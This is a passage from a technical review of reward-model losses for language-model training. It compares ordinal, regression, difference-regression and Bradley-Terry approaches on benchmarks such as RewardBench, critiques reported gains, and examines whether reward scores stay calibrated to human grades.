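|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best average on both benchmarks. It came first in seven of the twelve comparisons, well above the two expected if all six losses were equally good. But it lost the other five, and the other two ordinal losses did no better on average than the margin loss, so Afsharrad and colleagues overstate the results when they write that their ordinal methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines".

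The twelve comparisons also come from only six trained models per loss, each tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The symmetric loss came first on both benchmarks for two of its six models. With the Zephyr base model trained on HelpSteer2, it had the highest score on RM-Bench but tied for the lowest on RewardBench. Among the older losses, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six cases on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench.

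All of these results come from a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if Afsharrad and colleagues trained the models again. Several details in the paper suggest that they would change by a few points:

- The two versions of the ordered logit differ only in whether they learn three thresholds or six. If preferences really are symmetric, as Afsharrad and colleagues believe, thousands of labels should teach both versions nearly the same thresholds. Yet their RewardBench averages are 3.4 points apart, about twice the symmetric version's lead over the scaled loss.
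- The Mistral and Zephyr base models are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. With soft labels on HelpSteer2, one scored 69.4 on RewardBench and the other 80.7.
- The paper gives two sets of RM-Bench results for the symmetric loss with Llama and clean HelpSteer2 labels. The totals nearly agree (65.1 and 65.4), but the scores on the hardest comparisons are 48.7 and 41.8.
- When Afsharrad and colleagues moved three quarters of the training labels by one grade, the RewardBench score was 80.8. When they moved all of them, it was 84.6.

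Tuning may have favored the ordinal losses. Afsharrad and colleagues tuned the penalty on the thresholds for each base model and dataset, but they describe no similar search for the margins, weights or soft-label probabilities. The ordinal losses can also use the roughly 2,000 near-ties that their HelpSteer2 data seem to include, while the scaled loss gives ties no weight. A developer might count this as an advantage of ordinal losses, but it comes from having more usable data, not from how the loss treats a clear preference.

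The separate error analysis is hard to reconcile with the main results. It reports 282 errors for the symmetric loss and 433 for plain Bradley-Terry, which implies that the symmetric loss ranked 90.6% of pairs correctly. In the main results, its accuracy with the same base model and dataset is below 90% in three of the four categories. The reported 35% reduction in errors therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

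This study did not include regression, but a rough comparison with another study is possible because both used the same Llama base model. Ahrabian and colleagues report a RewardBench score of 84.2 for five-attribute regression, and Afsharrad and colleagues report 84.3 for the symmetric ordered logit. The labels, training length and tuning all differed, so the similar scores could be a coincidence. They give no reason to expect a large advantage for either loss.

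### Gains over unmatched baselines

Chen and colleagues report that their Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which learns a distribution over grades from plain preferences, improves accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The range comes from a table in which their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, while the public models averaged between 66.8 (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B) and 71.3 (GPT-4o).

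None of these baselines trained on Chen and colleagues' preference data, and neither did the other models in the table, whose results come from the AI company DeepSeek. GPT-4o is a general assistant, and the Skywork model starts from a different base model. The range therefore reflects differences in data, base model and loss together. When Chen and colleagues tested the loss alone, the gain over plain Bradley-Terry was at most 2.1 points.

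Their role-play experiment adds a stronger baseline, Bradley-Terry with a margin. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each loss and tested it on 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The score averages pair accuracy with three measures of whether the model put good responses first and bad ones last. After training on role-play data alone, plain Bradley-Terry scored 63.5, Bradley-Terry with a margin 64.2, and the new loss 64.3. With general preference data added, the scores were 66.3, 67.9 and 68.1. Adding a margin to Bradley-Terry therefore closed nearly all of its gap with the new loss. With the added data, the margin loss also had higher pair accuracy than the new loss, 75.3% against 74.4%.

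### Why the results disagree

Changing the base model affects scores more than changing the loss usually does. In the 40-model study, regression scores ranged from 53.9 to 88.1 on identical training data. Scores differed even between successive versions of the Tulu 3 Llama. Ahrabian and colleagues got 84.2 when they started from the version with only supervised fine-tuning, 81.6 from the version also trained on preferences, and 80.2 from the final version, which added reinforcement learning. Results for "Llama 8B" in two papers could therefore differ by four points just because the papers used different versions.

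The matched datasets are also small. A 70-billion-parameter model may already be so good at separating good responses from bad ones that a few thousand labels are enough to bring out this ability with almost any sensible loss. A smaller model has more to learn from the same labels, so the loss, the learning rate and the number of passes can matter more. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models overfit badly when trained for more than one pass, whereas Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes and used validation accuracy to choose a checkpoint. A loss that does well under one of these schedules may not do well under the other.

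### What pair accuracy leaves out

Pair accuracy depends only on which response in a pair gets the higher score. Suppose two reward models rank the same three of four pairs correctly, but the scores in every pair differ by 0.1 under the first model and by 5 under the second. Both have an accuracy of 75%. On the fourth pair, which both rank incorrectly, policy training with $\beta = 1$ makes the worse response about 1.1 times as likely as the better one under the first model, and about 148 times as likely under the second. Pair-accuracy benchmarks also never compare responses to different prompts, so they don't measure an advantage of regression, which is that a developer can filter its scores with a single cut-off.

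Measured accuracy also depends on the benchmark's labels. Wang and colleagues' best model came within 2.2 points of the Skywork model on the parts of Chat-Hard labeled by people, but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labeled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included judgments by GPT-4, so part of its lead probably reflects agreement with GPT-4's judgments.

Differences between losses can also disappear after policy training. Wang and colleagues turned the plain, margin and scaled losses into three versions of DPO, which had win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. Using their best reward model for both, they trained one policy with PPO and another with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that here compared four responses to each prompt. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult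 user requests with GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO policy scored 58.6 and the REINFORCE policy scored 85.0.

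## When is it better to train on rating differences than on ratings?

A developer with ratings for several responses to each prompt can train a reward model on the ratings or on the differences between them. This comparison is cleaner than the matched tests of regression against Bradley-Terry, because both losses can be squared errors on the same labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out when each is better. Training on differences is better when something about a prompt shifts all its ratings together and the reward model can't account for the shift, while ratings are better when responses to the same prompt seldom differ in the ways that matter.

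### One term apart

For two responses to the same prompt with ratings $g_j$ and $g_k$, difference regression minimizes

$$\big([r(x,y_j) - r(x,y_k)] - [g_j - g_k]\big)^2,$$

averaged over all pairs for a prompt and then over prompts. Let $e_j = r(x,y_j) - g_j$ be the error on one response and $\bar e$ the mean error over the prompt's $K$ responses. The ordinary regression loss for that prompt splits into two terms:

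$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^2$$

The first term measures errors in the gaps between responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's average level. The average squared error over pairs is the first term multiplied by $2K/(K-1)$, so difference regression is ordinary regression without the second term. If a model gives scores of 3 and 1 to responses graded 4 and 2, the loss on ratings is 1 and the loss on differences is 0.

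### How an offset can reverse a ranking

Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward is a sum,

$$f(x,y) + b(x),$$

where $f$ is a part that the reward model can learn and $b$ is an offset that can be any function of the prompt. Annotators might, for example, grade every answer to an easy question generously. If one person rates all the responses to a prompt, that person's harshness also becomes part of $b$.

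They construct a case with two prompts and two kinds of response. On a 0-to-4 scale, it could look like this:

| | Detailed answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 3.5 (25% of answers) | 3 (75% of answers) |
| Hard question | 0.5 (75% of answers) | 0 (25% of answers) |

Detailed answers are graded half a point higher than brief ones on both questions, and answers to the easy question are graded 3 points higher than answers of the same style to the hard one. If the reward model can detect only whether an answer is detailed, regression on ratings gives each style its average grade. Detailed answers average 1.25, because most of them are answers to the hard question, and brief answers average 2.25, so the model scores brief answers a full point higher.

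The reversed scores fit the ratings best, with an average squared error of 1.69. Scores with the correct half-point gap have an average squared error of at least 2.25, whatever constant is added to both. But the correct scores fit the differences better. Every pair of a detailed and a brief answer to the same question has a rating difference of +0.5, which the correct scores match exactly. The reversed scores predict −1, for a squared error of 2.25.

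More data makes regression on ratings more likely to produce this mistake. If the developer draws one of the two questions 100 times and uses regression on ratings to choose between the reversed scores and the correct ones (0.5 and 0), the probability of choosing the correct ones is below 0.02%. Difference regression needs only one draw in which the sampled answers include both styles. With two answers per draw, the probability of getting at least one such draw in ten is above 99%.

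The failure occurs only when the offset differs between prompts, the mix of responses differs along with it, and the model can't represent the offset. If both styles were equally common on both questions, their average ratings would be 2 and 1.5, and regression on ratings would recover the right gap. A large language model reads the prompt, so it could learn that answers to hard questions get lower grades. Offsets should therefore do the most harm when the reward model is small or linear, or when nothing in the prompt predicts them.

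### What the proofs cover

Lee and colleagues bound the error in the gaps, meaning the average squared error after subtracting each prompt's mean from both the predicted and the true rewards. First they let the developer choose from a finite list of candidate reward functions. With constants omitted from the terms in brackets, the bounds are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ratings:}\quad & 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)L\\
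\text{Differences:}\quad & \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)L
\end{aligned}$$

Here $N_x$ is the number of prompts, $N$ the total number of ratings, $\sigma^2$ the noise in a rating, $R$ the largest possible rating and $F$ the largest score any candidate gives. $L$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The misspecification term $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average squared error of any candidate on the true rewards, which was 1.69 in the example with two questions. More data does not shrink this term, but differencing removes it.

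Training on differences also divides the $FR$ term by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which helps when offsets make the ratings much larger than the gaps. The $F^2/N_x$ term stays in both bounds because more responses to old prompts don't show how the reward behaves on new ones.

These are upper limits, so a method with a smaller limit doesn't necessarily do better. The example with two questions proves that it does in one case.

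For linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of $d$ features, neither method always has the lower bound. Without an offset, the bounds are roughly:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ratings:}\quad & \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}\\
\text{Differences:}\quad & \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}
\end{aligned}$$

$d_C$ counts the directions in which responses to the same prompt vary, so it is never larger than $d$. $\alpha_0$ measures how far the most extreme raw features lie from typical ones, and $\alpha_C$ measures the same for feature differences. An offset adds $\varepsilon$ and several related terms to the first bound but adds nothing to the second.

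If a single feature equals 2 in 1% of responses and 1 in the rest, and the reward is proportional to it, every rating helps to estimate the feature's weight. But the feature differs between the two responses in only about 2% of pairs, and the rating differences in the other 98% are pure noise. Here $\alpha_0$ is about 2 and $\alpha_C$ about 7, and the weight estimated from differences has about 100 times the variance of the weight estimated from ratings. Regression on ratings has this advantage only because the model has no free constant, so the weight can be estimated from the level of the ratings. An offset would remove that information.

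The guarantee for differences requires the unexplained part of the reward to be the same for every response to a prompt. Lee and colleagues also prove that without this assumption, no method can avoid the misspecification penalty in the worst case. Real rating scales must break the assumption to some extent, because they have a top grade. If an easy question pushes every decent answer up to a 4, those answers all get the same rating, and subtracting ratings can't recover the differences in their quality.

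### The winner changes as the offset grows

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues separately varied the size of the offset and the rarity of useful contrasts. Each dataset had 200 prompts with eight responses each. Only one property of a response affected its value, and each prompt had a usual value for that property. Regret is the reward lost by choosing the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. The table shows the regret of regression on ratings minus the regret of difference regression, so positive numbers favor differences. The offset's size is relative to the typical size of the true reward.

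| Share of responses with the unusual value | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.0019 | +0.0090 | +0.0340 | +0.1250 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

At 2%, only about 30 of the 200 prompts have both kinds of response. Training on ratings does better without an offset, the methods are nearly level at an offset of 0.25, and training on differences does clearly better from 0.5 upward. In this row, differencing is at most 0.004 worse than training on ratings and up to 0.25 better. When no prompts have both kinds of response, differencing fails badly whatever the offset.

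Even when the responses to a prompt vary, training on rating differences can do worse than training on ratings if the responses rarely differ in the property that determines their value. In a second simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the responses as varied as before but changed which property determined their value. When value depended on properties that often differed within a prompt, both methods had almost no regret. As value came to depend more on the property that rarely differed, regression on ratings began to outperform training on differences. A developer could expect the same result if value depends mostly on correctness and the sampled answers differ in tone and length but almost never in correctness.

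Developers rarely know how large the offsets are, but they can mix the two losses and choose the proportions by cross-validation. Lee and colleagues held out whole prompts and measured the error on differences, because a held-out loss on ratings would favor models that had learned the offset. The resulting regret was close to that of the better method wherever useful contrasts existed. The procedure failed where there were no useful contrasts, because the problem wasn't detectable in the held-out differences either.

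### Language-model responses with many labels

Lee and colleagues then collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets and generated 1,000 responses to each with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the model frozen, represented each response by the average of the model's internal states, and trained only a linear scorer on those averages. Three public reward models supplied the ratings. They trained the scorers on 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 rated responses each, and used them to pick the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts.

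With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three sources of ratings. At 512 responses, it cut regret by 9.7% and 13.0% with ratings from two Skywork models and by 24.0% with ratings from a third model, ArmoRM. With fewer than 64, it had no significant advantage that held across all three sources.

Human datasets have far fewer responses per prompt. Sixty-four responses to each of 800 prompts make 51,200 rated responses, more than twice as many as HelpSteer2 has, on less than a tenth as many prompts. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, the smallest number in the experiment.

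It also matters whether the ratings come from people or a reward model. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, whereas subtracting one noisy human rating from another doubles the variance of the noise. Reward models may also have unusually large offsets. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2's validation responses, and about none of the variation in the human ratings. The six included two of the three models that Lee and colleagues used. Bradley-Terry training leaves the offset free, which could explain this result for the Skywork models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ArmoRM learned from ratings and showed the largest gain from differencing.

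The proofs cover only squared error. A Bradley-Terry loss also cancels the offset, but Lee and colleagues leave open whether it has the same trade-off between bias and variance. In their one experiment with such a loss, they trained scorers to guide a search through steps of mathematical reasoning. With a linear head, the pairwise scorer solved 16 of 100 problems and the rating-regression scorer solved 15. With a small neural network, they solved 13 and 10. Lee and colleagues ran only one search per method, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

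### The same test on human ratings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the two approaches on human labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using either the full regression loss or the same loss without the term for the prompt's mean, which amounts to difference regression. They averaged each result over five training runs.

In the original HelpSteer dataset, which has four responses per prompt, 26% of the variation in ratings lies between prompts. Difference regression ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better than training on ratings did. Pair accuracy was 76.1% against 75.3% for the larger model and 74.2% against 73.4% for the smaller one. On HelpSteer2 pairs, where there is almost no variation between prompts to remove, the larger model did better when trained on ratings (68.1% against 65.0%).

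Both results fit the theory, but a control casts doubt on the second. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski shuffled the mean ratings among prompts, which in effect adds a random offset to each prompt's ratings. The model trained on these ratings reached 66.4%, also above difference regression, although shuffled means carry no information about which of two responses is better. They had tuned the learning rate and other settings for regression on ratings and reused them for the other losses, so part of the 3.1-point gap may come from poor tuning of difference regression.

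Training on rating differences was more clearly worse when the task was to filter responses across prompts. Each model kept the 30% of held-out HelpSteer responses that it scored highest. For the larger model, the responses kept after training on ratings had an average grade 0.118 points higher than those kept after training on differences. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.095 points.

A prompt's level is useful information, because some prompts really did receive better answers. Removing the level from a finished reward model has a similar effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated extra responses to each prompt and subtracted their average score from each candidate's score. This kept the order within each prompt but lowered the average grade of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for six reward models. It is less clear whether this matters for later training, since policies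 trained on data filtered with and without the subtraction performed about equally well.

### Order within a prompt and order across prompts

Sun and colleagues, who argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, call a learned reward $\hat r$ order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward $r$:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

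Any loss that achieves this works, including one that predicts no probabilities. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They use the classifier's output, before it is converted to a probability, as the reward. This is the reverse of differencing, since it turns pairs into labels for single responses.

Sun and colleagues prove that a model that almost always agrees with annotators' choices will also tend to agree with the true order, even though annotators make mistakes. When the theorem's error parameter is 0.05, annotators must be right about 97% of the time on nearly all pairs, and even then the theorem guarantees the correct order for somewhat less than 80% of pairs.

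The definition also covers responses to different prompts, so difference regression cannot ensure that a model meets it. In the example with two questions, the correct scores of 0.5 and 0 rank the answers to each question properly, but they also place a detailed answer to the hard question, worth 0.5, above a brief answer to the easy one, worth 3. That mistake matters for filtering with a single cut-off, but not for best-of-n.

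A reward model can learn this wider order from comparisons across prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that these comparisons also make the labels more accurate, because the gaps in quality are larger on average and so easier to judge. In one of their worked cases, annotators choose correctly in 67.5% of comparisons within a prompt. If average quality varies as much between prompts as within them, the same formula gives 72.5% for comparisons across prompts.

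Sun and colleagues used reward models as annotators in their experiments. Six language models generated the responses, and the researchers used the learned rewards to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Training on comparisons across prompts gave better choices than training on comparisons within prompts. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Regression on ratings has its advantage under the same condition, when the responses to a prompt differ too little in quality.

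Comparisons across prompts also bring the offset back. If annotators compared detailed answers to one of the two questions with brief answers to the other, the brief answer would win nine times out of ten, because most brief answers are to the easy question. Sun and colleagues couldn't have found this problem with their simulated annotators, because they treated a reward model's scores as the truth, including their level on each prompt. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that such comparisons make sense only if people judge all responses by one reward that is comparable across prompts. A model may learn little from them if that reward changes abruptly from one prompt to the next.

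## Do reward scores keep the meaning of the grades?

In HelpSteer2, a grade of 3 means mostly helpful. Whether a reward model's score of 3 means the same depends largely on the loss. Losses for absolute ratings tie the score to the rating scale. Plain Bradley-Terry training constrains only the differences between scores. A developer can restore some of the grades' meaning after training, but not all of it.

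### Three kinds of calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's predictions and the grades people gave. A reward model can predict a mean grade, a preference or a distribution of grades, and it can be well calibrated for one but badly for another.

Grade calibration compares the score with the mean grade. Among all the responses that score 3, the human grades should average 3:

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid r(x,y) = s] = s$$

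Squared error targets this directly.

Preference calibration compares predicted probabilities with choices. Among all the pairs where the model predicts a 70% chance that people prefer the first response, they should prefer it 70% of the time:

$$P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \sigma(\Delta) = p\big) = p$$

Plain Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds of the votes between them. Margins and unequal weights move the best gap away from those log-odds. With soft labels, the best gap is the log-odds of whatever probability the developer assigned to the grade.

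Distribution calibration compares the predicted probability of every grade with the actual spread of grades. Classification losses target it, as do ordinal losses if annotators disagree in the way the ordinal model assumes. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, responses with the same predicted distribution must receive grades in exactly the predicted proportions. The weak version checks one grade at a time. Suppose a model predicts bad, normal and good with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for half the responses, and 40%, 30% and 30% for the other half. If "normal" makes up 20% of the grades in one half and 40% in the other, it averages 30%, so the prediction for "normal" passes the weak test despite being wrong in both halves.

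A model with strong distribution calibration also has calibrated expected grades. The reverse doesn't hold, because a score can match the mean grade without showing whether raters disagreed.

A model can have perfect grade calibration and still be useless for ranking, for example if it gives every response the dataset's average grade. Calibration also depends on which labels the developer keeps. If the developer drops contested pairs, as Wang and colleagues did, a model calibrated to the remaining pairs will be too confident about which response a new annotator would choose.

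### Perfect ranking, wrong numbers

Suppose responses C, D and E to one prompt have mean grades of 3, 2 and 1. Of the people who compare them, 80% prefer C to D, 80% prefer D to E, and 94% prefer C to E. The table shows three reward models that rank every pair correctly.

| Scores for C, D and E | Average error as grades | Average error as preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 7 percentage points |
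| 1.39, 0, −1.39 | 2.0 | 0 |
| −5, −15, −25 | 17 | 15 percentage points |

The first model has perfect grade calibration, but its gap of 1 between C and D predicts that 73% of people prefer C. The second model has the gap of 1.39 needed to predict the correct share, 80%, but its scores can't be used as grades. Scores can't meet both standards here, because grade calibration requires gaps in grade points and preference prediction requires gaps in log-odds. The third model meets neither standard and predicts a near-unanimous preference in every pair.

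The last column is the expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes it by sorting the $n$ predictions into bins of similar probability:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{actual frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\big|$$

A model with an error of 0.1 is off by 10 percentage points on average.

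### From 0-to-4 grades to −33.5

Wang and colleagues report that their regression models' scores typically stay between 0 and 4. The scores of their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on the responses in RewardBench.

That Bradley-Terry model began as a regression model, so its scores started out near the 0-to-4 scale. One pass of pairwise training moved them off that scale, because the loss doesn't penalize a model for lowering both scores in a pair by the same amount. The final step also enlarged the changes from pairwise training, so the loss alone might have produced a narrower range.

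Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated, but staying within the scale is weak evidence of calibration, since a model that scored every response 2 would also stay within it. They also conclude that the score means little in isolation, because a response with a score of −15 is equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one in its pair. The conclusion is right, but the equal odds don't establish it. RewardBench pairs some good responses with great ones, so even a perfectly calibrated grade would have some value at which chosen and rejected responses were equally common.

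### Which uses need more than order

| Use | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Order within a prompt |
| Keeping the best 30% of a pool | Order across prompts |
| Keeping every response that is at least mostly helpful | The level of each score |
| Adding up scores for several attributes | Gap sizes, in comparable units |
| Blocking a response when the risk is above 5% | A probability |

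By this standard, regression suits every kind of filtering. Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to the same prompt.

Adding scores for different attributes can rank responses badly even within a single prompt. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model scores two responses −10 and −13 for helpfulness, and a regression model scores them 1 and 3.5 for correctness. The sums are −9 and −9.5, so the developer picks the first response, which is mostly wrong. The Bradley-Terry model's arbitrary offset cancels when the two sums are compared, but its scores are still in different units from the regression model's.

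Offsets also distort uncertainty estimates when a developer trains several reward models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Two models with identical gaps but offsets of 0 and 10 seem to disagree strongly about every response. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore include a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pushes the average score for every prompt toward zero. This makes the models comparable, but a prompt's average score still doesn't show whether it received good answers.

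### Calibrating a finished model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for uses such as safety filters, because a single Bradley-Terry score isn't a probability. For preferences, the layer can divide every score by the same number, which the developer can choose on held-out pairs. In the example, dividing the third model's scores by 7.2 shrinks its gaps from 10 to 1.39, which gives the right predicted shares and keeps the order the same.

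To recover grades, the developer can fit a curve from scores to mean grades on some rated responses. In the example, a straight line is enough: dividing a score by 10 and adding 3.5 turns −5, −15 and −25 into 3, 2 and 1. But if the model scores everything 10 points higher on a second prompt, where three responses also have grades of 3, 2 and 1, then a score of −5 belongs to a 3 on the first prompt and a 2 on the second. The best curve gives both responses a 2.5, which is correct on average but half a grade off for each. More ratings won't help, because the score alone doesn't reveal the prompt's offset. Such offsets are common in practice, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in six reward models.

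Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether a developer can add thresholds to a finished model. They trained three 8-billion-parameter Llama models on HelpSteer2 for five passes, each with a different pairwise loss, and froze them. They then fitted six thresholds to each model's reward gaps with the ordered logit loss. For comparison, they trained a fourth model that learned its thresholds and rewards together. The table shows how well each model predicted the seven grades from −3 to +3 on 448 test pairs. The last row is an estimate for a model that always predicts 0, based on the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

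| Method | Average error in grades | Exact | Within one grade | Within two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordered logit, trained jointly | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Always guessing 0 | about 1.4 | about 22% | about 55% | about 83% |

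Joint training clearly does best, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting thresholds later can't recover the strength of preferences. But all three fitted models do worse than a constant guess on every measure, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The soft-label model fit poorly even on its own training pairs, getting only 14.7% exactly right.

The method has two likely weaknesses. It fitted the thresholds to the training pairs, where five passes of training have probably made the score gaps wider than they are on new pairs. It also adjusted only the thresholds, but the ordered logit assumes a fixed amount of annotator error, so a model whose gaps are ten times too wide also needs a divisor for those gaps. A fairer test would fit the divisor and the thresholds on held-out pairs. Joint training might still do better, partly because the jointly trained model also ranks responses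 better, and adjusting thresholds can't correct a wrong ranking.

Elsewhere, the paper reports much higher figures for joint training, about 55% exact and 85% within one grade. These come from validation data in HelpSteer3, a different dataset, and the paper's introduction quotes the 85% without naming the dataset. The figures for HelpSteer2 are 29.7% and 72.5%. A dataset with more of its grades in one category is easier to predict, so the higher figures aren't evidence of progress.

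Afsharrad and colleagues also cite the smaller size of the ordered logit's mistakes as evidence that it is better calibrated. When plain Bradley-Terry ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 3.83 points on average and by as much as 20. The ordered logit's average was 0.50, with no error above about 2.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those averages correspond to 98% and 62% confidence in the wrong answer, so the difference matters to anyone who uses the raw scores. But the ordered logit's penalty on thresholds shrinks all its scores, including those for pairs it ranks correctly. Dividing every Bradley-Terry score by 7.6 would also lower its average error to 0.50, without changing any rankings. A better comparison would measure each model's errors against its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

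### Measuring the spacing of scores

Sometimes the relative spacing of scores matters more than their units. If a system must choose between an answer that is reliably mediocre and one that is usually good but occasionally terrible, it needs to know how much worse terrible is than mediocre. Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) alongside ResponseRank to measure this spacing separately from order. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the true distance between them with the predicted distance:

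$$\text{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X) - u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X) - \hat u(X')|\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true value and $\hat u$ is the model's score. A PDC of 1 means the spacing is exactly right, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about distances.

All three models in the example have a PDC of 1, because C, D and E are equally spaced in each. A model with scores of 3, 2.9 and 0 also ranks them correctly, but its PDC over the three pairs is only 0.53. PDC ignores order because it uses absolute values, so scores of −3, −2 and −1 would also get a PDC of 1, even though they rank every pair the wrong way round. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore intend PDC as a supplement to accuracy.

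ResponseRank compares the PDC with calibration error by distorting simulated scores in controlled ways. Reversing preferences or stretching all the scores changed the calibration error but not the PDC, while shuffling the sizes of the gaps lowered the PDC. In simulations with known values, the ResponseRank method had a higher median PDC than plain Bradley-Terry, so its extra information about preference strength improved the spacing of the scores.

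Real preference data have no true values to compare the scores with, and the main results on human text measure only accuracy. A developer could compare the scores with mean ratings instead, but noise in the ratings would lower the correlation. Averaging the ratings would also treat the steps between grades as equal, an assumption that many of these losses are designed to avoid.

### Direct measurements

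Researchers have only recently begun to measure the calibration error of reward models, and the studies so far don't compare regression, ordinal and pairwise losses on the same human grades.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model tracks absolute quality. They grouped its nine grades into bad, normal and good, and compared its predictions for RewardBench responses with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The calibration error was 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10.6% after training on preferences, and 5.2% after training with quality labels as well. Adding the quality labels also lowered the model's RewardBench score, so calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. The calibration gain from these labels may be overstated, since GPT-4o helped to produce both the training labels and the test labels.

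Experts also picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained only on preferences mostly scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. With quality labels, the scores moved to 7–9 for the good responses and 1–3 for the bad ones. So the scores have some absolute meaning, but the test leaves out mediocre responses, where a cut-off is hardest to place.

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four responses to each prompt. They converted the scores into probabilities that each response is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small error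 can ruin a whole answer.

Part of that correlation is automatic. If a model is always almost certain, its calibration error nearly equals its error rate, so higher accuracy lowers it. The benchmark also has a designated right answer, so the test doesn't show whether 70% of people would choose a response to which the model gives a 70% probability. It doesn't show how well the models predict pairs either, because Thies and colleagues prove that a model's probabilities can be calibrated for the top choice but not for pairs, and the reverse.

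Pairwise probabilities were fairly well calibrated in *RewardUQ*, which trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on about 62,000 preference pairs. It compared four methods for estimating uncertainty, all with losses of the Bradley-Terry form. On RewardBench, the calibration error stayed below 0.1 for every method. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had excluded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 on validation data. Even so, the results show that Bradley-Terry training can produce usable probabilities for pairs while leaving the level of each score arbitrary.

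## What happens when annotators use the rating scale differently?

A score of 3 can keep its meaning as a grade only if annotators mean roughly the same thing by a 3, and often they don't. Some losses cancel these differences, while others build them into the reward.

### Shifted, stretched and lopsided scales

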